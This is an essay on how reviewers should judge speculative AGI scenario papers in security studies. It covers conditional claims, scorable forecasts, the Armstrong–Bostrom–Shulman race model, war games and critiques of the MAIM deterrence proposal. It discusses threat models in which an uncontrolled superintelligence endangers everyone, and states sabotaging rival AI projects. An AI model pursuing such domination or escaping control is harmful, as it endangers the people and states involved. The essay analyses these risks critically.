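A conditional analysis should state what the assumed AI can do and who has it, but need not say when it will arrive. CNAS's 2026 report on the United States and China did this for four phases: both states are pursuing AGI, one is close to it, one has it, or both have it. The report also warned that the phases might be hard to tell apart if nobody can see AGI arrive.

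A conditional argument can assume its own conclusion, as when a paper about military power starts from a machine that can defeat any army. Reviewers should therefore check that the paper describes the machine's abilities separately from their political effects. They should also ask for some reason to take the assumption seriously, since a paper can reason well from a far-fetched one.

The author should then explain how the ability would become state power. CNAS argues that AGI would make a state stronger only if it performed specific valuable tasks more cheaply than the alternatives. An author who says that AGI would strengthen an army should name the task, say how armies do it now and compare the costs. But a detailed mechanism can persuade readers more than it should. If an argument has ten steps and each has a 90% chance of holding, all ten hold only 35% of the time. Authors should say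 which step they trust least.

Authors should also say what would make them give up a claim, and considering a rival view can help them do this. RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* describes competition over AI as a marathon to spread the technology, whereas many in national security see it as a sprint to a finish line. A later RAND study suggests that states that lose the sprint could pull ahead afterwards if they are slightly better at managing risks and recovering from disruption. An author who believes in the sprint could agree to abandon that view if states that led in earlier kinds of AI usually lost their lead within a few years.

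Authors can satisfy this rule too easily by naming a refutation that nobody could observe until AGI exists, which would not help a government decide now whether to race. Reviewers should ask for at least one that could be observed within a few years.

### Forecasts that someone can score

An author who makes a prediction should give a probability, a deadline and an event defined clearly enough that strangers would agree on whether it happened. Readers can then score the forecast. A common method, the Brier score, squares the difference between the probability and the result (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not), so lower is better.

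Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, estimated about a 25% chance that Chinese sabotage, or the threat of it, would slow American AI development by at least six months. This is more useful than saying that sabotage "could" slow development, but Delaney gave no deadline, so nobody can ever mark the forecast wrong. With a deadline of 2035, its Brier score, where lower is better, would be 0.06 if no such delay had happened by then and 0.56 if one had. Someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

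One forecast's score is weak evidence of skill, because events with a 25% chance happen quite often. Judging a forecaster takes dozens of forecasts, and the most important ones may not be settled until after the author has retired. Authors could reduce this problem by adding short-term forecasts that follow from the same reasoning, such as whether any government will publicly accuse another of sabotaging an AI data centre by the end of 2028.

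### A formal model of an AI race

Mathematical models require authors to state their assumptions. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams that race to build a very powerful AI and can go faster by neglecting safety. Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute released it as a technical report. Arms races are a central subject of security studies, but the paper was published in 2016 in *AI & Society* rather than in a security studies journal. *AI & Society* later published Carayannis and Draper's peace treaty as well.

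In the model, each of n teams has a capability drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, μ. Each team also chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. The AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values another team's success at 1 − e, where e measures enmity, so the teams do not care who wins when e is 0, and a rival's success is as bad as a disaster when e is 1.

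Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, even its own, and that one team considers cutting its safety by a tiny amount.

1. The cut raises its chance of winning by that amount divided by μ.
2. Winning instead of letting a rival win is worth s × e to the team.
3. The cut also makes a disaster more likely if the team wins, and its chance of winning is 1/n.
4. The team stops cutting when the gain, se/μ, equals the loss, 1/n. This gives s = μ/(en), or complete safety if μ is at least as large as en.

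The chance of disaster is 1 − μ/(en), where e is the enmity between teams and n is the number of teams. If μ is 1, two teams that are bitter enemies (e = 1) run a 50% risk, and five such teams run an 80% risk. Halving the enmity lowers the risk to zero for two teams and to 60% for five.

Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that information makes the race more dangerous. For the two bitter enemies, the risk rises from 50% to 67% if each knows its own capability, and stays at 67% if each also knows the other's. A team that knows a rival is close behind has more reason to cut corners.

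The model by Armstrong and colleagues seems to contradict Sarah Kreps's argument, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, that rivals would be safer developing AGI in view of each other. But Kreps feared that a state would assume the worst and attack, and the model doesn't allow for attacks. The two analyses concern different dangers, so a government would need to judge which is greater. Readers can see the difference quickly because Armstrong and colleagues state their assumptions.

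The model's assumptions are also its weakness. Armstrong and colleagues assume that the first AI will be extremely powerful, which is much of what sceptics dispute, and that no team can steal the design or catch up later. They acknowledge that enmity could differ between teams and that information could be uncertain. Nobody can measure μ for real AI projects, so the percentages are not forecasts. In the model, more teams usually mean more danger, but extra teams make the race safer if each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a great deal. A reviewer could accept the model as a way to explore such effects and still reject a paper that presented the 50% as the real risk of disaster.

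### War games and expert surveys

In a war game, people play the leaders and researchers record what they decide. CNAS wants American policymakers to run a scenario exercise on how and when they might block a Chinese AGI project. Games suit this question because the answer depends on fear and judgement, which Armstrong and colleagues' model reduces to one number.

Authors should publish a game's rules, play it many times and change one feature at a time. Suppose players start a war in four of five games when they cannot see the rival's progress, and in one of five when they can. If visibility made no difference, chance would still produce a gap at least that large in the same direction about 10% of the time. Ten games would be weak evidence, and most published games are played fewer times than that. A game also cannot show whether the AI in it could exist, since the designers decide what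 it can do.

In a structured survey, experts assess each step of an argument separately, work from the same definition of AGI and can revise their answers after reading each other's reasons. Such surveys are good at showing where experts disagree but less good at settling who is right, since nobody has a record of predicting what happens after AGI. The 18-year gap between the median dates in two surveys from spring 2026 suggests that the choice of experts also matters a great deal.

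### Interests and editors

Authors should say who employs and pays them, and what they would gain if readers believed them. RAND says it funded *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* with income from its operations and gifts from philanthropic supporters, and it points readers to a list of donors. For its AGI collection, RAND added that donors have no influence over its findings. Readers can look up the donors, but they have to trust RAND's claim about influence. Disclosure can't show whether an interest affected the argument, and it will lead some readers to dismiss a good paper because of who paid for it.

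Editors could make two changes of their own. They could add a technical reviewer from computer science, who would answer a few set questions:

- Has the author described the assumed ability clearly?
- Does the paper misreport what current AI can do?
- Would a machine with this ability really have the others that the author gives it?

Editors should not ask a technical reviewer whether AGI is coming or treat a low score as a veto, since experts in Boudreau and colleagues' experiment gave lower scores to proposals close to their own research. Good technical reviewers may also be hard to find, because AI researchers get little credit for reviewing IR papers and many work for the companies whose claims are in dispute. Reviewers should disclose their interests too.

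A journal could also print scenario papers in a labelled section with its own published criteria. Readers would then know that reviewers had checked the reasoning and the facts but were not vouching for the prediction. *AI & Society* did something similar when it printed Carayannis and Draper's article as an "Open Forum" piece. But hiring committees may count such papers for less, which would put off the young scholars the field most needs. Journalists and officials may also drop the label when they quote the papers.

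### Rewriting one claim

*The AGI Rideout Strategy* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) describes a belief that could drive an all-out race, that the first state to achieve AGI will have an overwhelming and lasting advantage over its rivals. A manuscript might shorten this to "the first state to build AGI will dominate". A reviewer could not assess that sentence, but the author could fix it in stages.

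1. **Replace "AGI" with an ability.** The first state whose AI can do AI research without human help will dominate.
2. **Replace "first" with a lead.** Being a week ahead would hardly matter, so the claim becomes that a state with such AI a year before any rival will dominate.
3. **Replace "dominate" with something people could observe.** Such a state will be able to make a nuclear-armed rival concede something it had refused, without a war.
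4. **Add the mechanism.** It will do this because its AI finds flaws in the rival's networks faster than the rival can repair them, so it can credibly threaten one blackout after another.
5. **Drop the forecast.** "Will" becomes "could", and the sentence begins with "if".
6. **Say what would refute it.** The author lists observations that would count against the claim.

The result is longer:

> If a state had AI that could do AI research without human help a year before any rival, it could find flaws in a nuclear-armed rival's networks faster than the rival could repair them. By threatening repeated blackouts, it could win a concession the rival had refused. The claim would be wrong if rivals usually matched new AI abilities within a few months, if defenders with weaker AI could still repair networks in time, or if a threat of nuclear retaliation stopped the blackouts.

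Reviewers can now divide the work. A cybersecurity specialist can judge whether repairs would keep up. Operators of power and water systems sometimes leave flaws unrepaired for years, which supports the author's claim. A historian of technology can check how long rivals have taken to catch up. A deterrence scholar would probably attack the third condition, because threatening a nuclear power's electricity supply is very risky. I expect the claim to fail there, unless the author can explain why the rival would not threaten to retaliate.

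Even if it failed, a state might still dominate in another way, such as through much faster economic growth, but that would need a separate paper.

### *Superintelligence Strategy* and its critics

Dan Hendrycks, who co-wrote the ten-part test of AGI, also co-wrote the widely cited paper *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) with Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang. *Superintelligence Strategy* proposes Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), which is modelled on mutual assured destruction, the Cold War situation in which neither superpower dared attack because the other could destroy it in return.

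Hendrycks and colleagues reason that a rival's superintelligence would threaten a state's survival whether or not the rival could control it. With control, the rival could dominate everyone else, and without it, the machine could endanger everyone. States would therefore sabotage any project that came close to building one, and since every state knows this, none would dare to race. The sabotage could begin with spying and secret tampering, then escalate to open cyberattacks, missile strikes on data centres and wider hostilities. They think defence is impractical, because an underground data centre could take three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one and push the total cost to several hundred billion dollars.

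Much of this work would meet these standards. Hendrycks and colleagues avoid the term AGI because AI might master calculus before it can drive, so there is "no clear finish line". They name three abilities to watch instead: highly sophisticated cyberattacks, expert-level virology and fully autonomous AI research. Their main argument doesn't depend on a predicted date, and they explain how each side would act and why.

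"Superintelligence Strategy" makes a claim about the present that would fail a better standard of evidence. Its abstract says that mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) "already describes the strategic picture" between AI superpowers, but an appendix says that the dynamic "may soon exist". A reviewer should ask which is meant, and ask for one case of a government holding back an AI project because it feared sabotage. The chapter on deterrence contains none. Two of the paper's historical examples also give the claim little support. The United States considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s but left it alone, and China tested a bomb in 1964. Stuxnet did damage Iran's programme, but its makers kept it secret, and a threat can only deter people who know about it.

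It is unclear what evidence would disprove Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), the theory that the threat of sabotage deters states from racing to superintelligence. If no state races, the reason could be fear of sabotage, cost or difficulty. The theory's proponents suggest measuring MAIM by the number of serious undiscovered software flaws that could disable a major AI project. That count would show whether states can sabotage each other, but not whether the threat changes anyone's plans.

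Critics responded quickly, mostly outside the journals. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) assessed the proposals the same month in RAND's *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*. Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, broke the argument into four claims, the first being that superintelligence leads to world domination. The most damaging objection seems to me to be the one in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, that MAIM depends on the United States and China being able to see each other's progress. A state could miss a real advance and act too late, or mistake ordinary work for a threat and attack for no reason.

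The comparison with nuclear weapons is not enough to justify a policy, because it supports opposite ones. Cold War stability depended on each side being able to destroy the other's cities but not its missiles. Hendrycks and colleagues want data centres to stay vulnerable, as cities were. Frelinger and Mueller also draw on the Cold War, but they want to make the AI industry more resilient, which treats data centres more like missiles. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, combines resilience with mutual restraint as an alternative to threats of preventive war. A good reviewer would have asked Hendrycks and colleagues to justify comparing data centres to cities rather than missiles.

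Delaney's restatement is the easiest version to review. It has three premises, each with a probability that depends on the ones before it:

1. China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence (70%).
2. China then delays American AI development by at least six months through sabotage (60%).
3. The United States backs down rather than risk a world war (60%).

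Delaney gives the strongest reasons on each side. For instance, the United States could expand its projects so gradually that China never saw a clear moment to act. But uncertainty can also deter, since Russia does not know exactly which intrusion would lead a NATO country to shoot down its aircraft.

Multiplying the three probabilities gives 25%, which Delaney describes as the chance of a delay of at least six months. But the second premise already includes that delay, so the chance of the delay is the product of the first two probabilities, 42%. The 25% is the chance of a delay followed by an American retreat. Readers can catch this mistake only because Delaney wrote down the definitions and the numbers, though the probabilities are still one person's judgement.

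For *Superintelligence Strategy*, a journal should also have asked Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang to declare their interests. At the time, Wang ran Scale AI, a company that sold data to AI developers and worked for the US military, and the paper urges states to use more AI in their armed forces. With those interests declared and the claim that MAIM already exists removed, the paper would suit a scenario section as a study of whether two states that could see and sabotage each other's AI projects would still race.

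### An article on the end of war

Zweibelson argues in *Strong Artificial Intelligence* (Marine Corps University Press, February 2026) that AGI requires a new philosophy of war, which he calls "techno-eschatology". Eschatology is religious thought about the end of the world. Lindsay used the word to mock talk of AGI, but Zweibelson uses it seriously. He takes from the game theorist Anatol Rapoport the idea that some people see history as leading to a final battle, after which there will be no more wars.

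Zweibelson's paper opens with a story in which American and Chinese AGI systems destroy each other on 27 May 2030 and leave humanity with seventeenth-century technology. Zweibelson then describes "phantasmal war", in which a machine attacks a society's shared sense of what is real. The machine would not need to defeat an army, because soldiers would no longer know why they should leave their barracks.

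The article would fail as research, for several reasons.

- **The definition changes.** Zweibelson introduces AGI and superintelligence as the same thing, then writes that getting from one to the other might take less than a year.
- **The dates are loose.** He calls 2027 to 2030 the most crucial period humanity may ever have, then allows for estimates that are wrong by a decade or two.
- **A statistic is wrong.** He reports that one in three experts in a survey by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom believed AI would harm or eliminate humanity. The experts had in fact put the chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome at about one in three, which is a different result.
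- **Nothing could refute the main claim.** He writes that people may lose a phantasmal war without noticing that it happened. If so, an ordinary peaceful day is as consistent with his theory as a defeat.

He also sorts people into "boomers", "doomers" and "groomers", and describes the first group, who doubt that AGI is coming, as in denial. He acknowledges that a shortage of data or other bottlenecks could delay AGI, but a reviewer would ask him to answer the group's doubts before labelling its members.

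Zweibelson meets the standard on disclosure, with a note that he directs a strategic innovation group at US Space Command and that the views are his own.

One of the article's stories could lead to publishable work. In it, 80% of Taiwan's people suddenly stop opposing unification with China, and the remaining 20% seem to be those who don't use certain social media or have much access to computers. Researchers could test a small version of this by randomly assigning volunteers to spend several weeks with a persuasive AI and measuring whether they change their minds about something that matters deeply to them. If their opinions hardly moved, a sudden collapse in opposition to unification would look less likely, though a stronger AI might be more persuasive.

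The other part is theoretical. Clausewitz thought of war as a way for people to pursue political aims, and Zweibelson asks whether his theory still applies when a machine can choose its own aims. A scholar could write a good essay on that question without any dates or fiction.

### Two objections

Reviewers can test many parts of a scenario, even though nobody can test the whole in advance, and none of the faults above took a working AGI to find. Some scholars will still say that these standards would only make speculation look scientific. But a journal that followed them would reject untestable claims, such as Zweibelson's undetectable war.

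The worry about false precision is more serious. Delaney's 70% looks like a measurement, and officials may treat it as one. Authors can reduce the danger by giving ranges and showing how much the result depends on their estimates. If each of Delaney's three probabilities were ten points lower, the result would fall from 25% to 15%, and if each were ten points higher, it would rise to 39%. A paper might also meet every standard and still be useless because the AI capability it assumes never arrives. Editors can reduce that loss by limiting the space they give to such papers.

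The other objection is that a section for scenario papers would attract advocacy from AI companies, which have staff to write papers and a financial interest in the subject. This would be a problem even if reviewers became no more lenient. In the invented journal with the more accurate filter, seven of the 12 printed papers, or 58%, were sound. If advocates doubled the number of unsound submissions from 90 to 180 and the filter stayed equally accurate, the journal would print 10 unsound papers with its seven sound ones, so only 41% would be sound.

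Editors could commission some of the papers themselves, cap the number they print and refuse claims that rest on company data outsiders cannot check. They could also invite a critic to reply in the same issue, much as *International Security* printed Gartzke and Kello together on cyberwar. A complete ban on company authors would be a mistake, because they know things about their systems that scholars don't, and it would do little to limit their influence. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang put *Superintelligence Strategy* online themselves, and it became one of the best-known works on the subject without any journal reviewer asking whether MAIM already existed.
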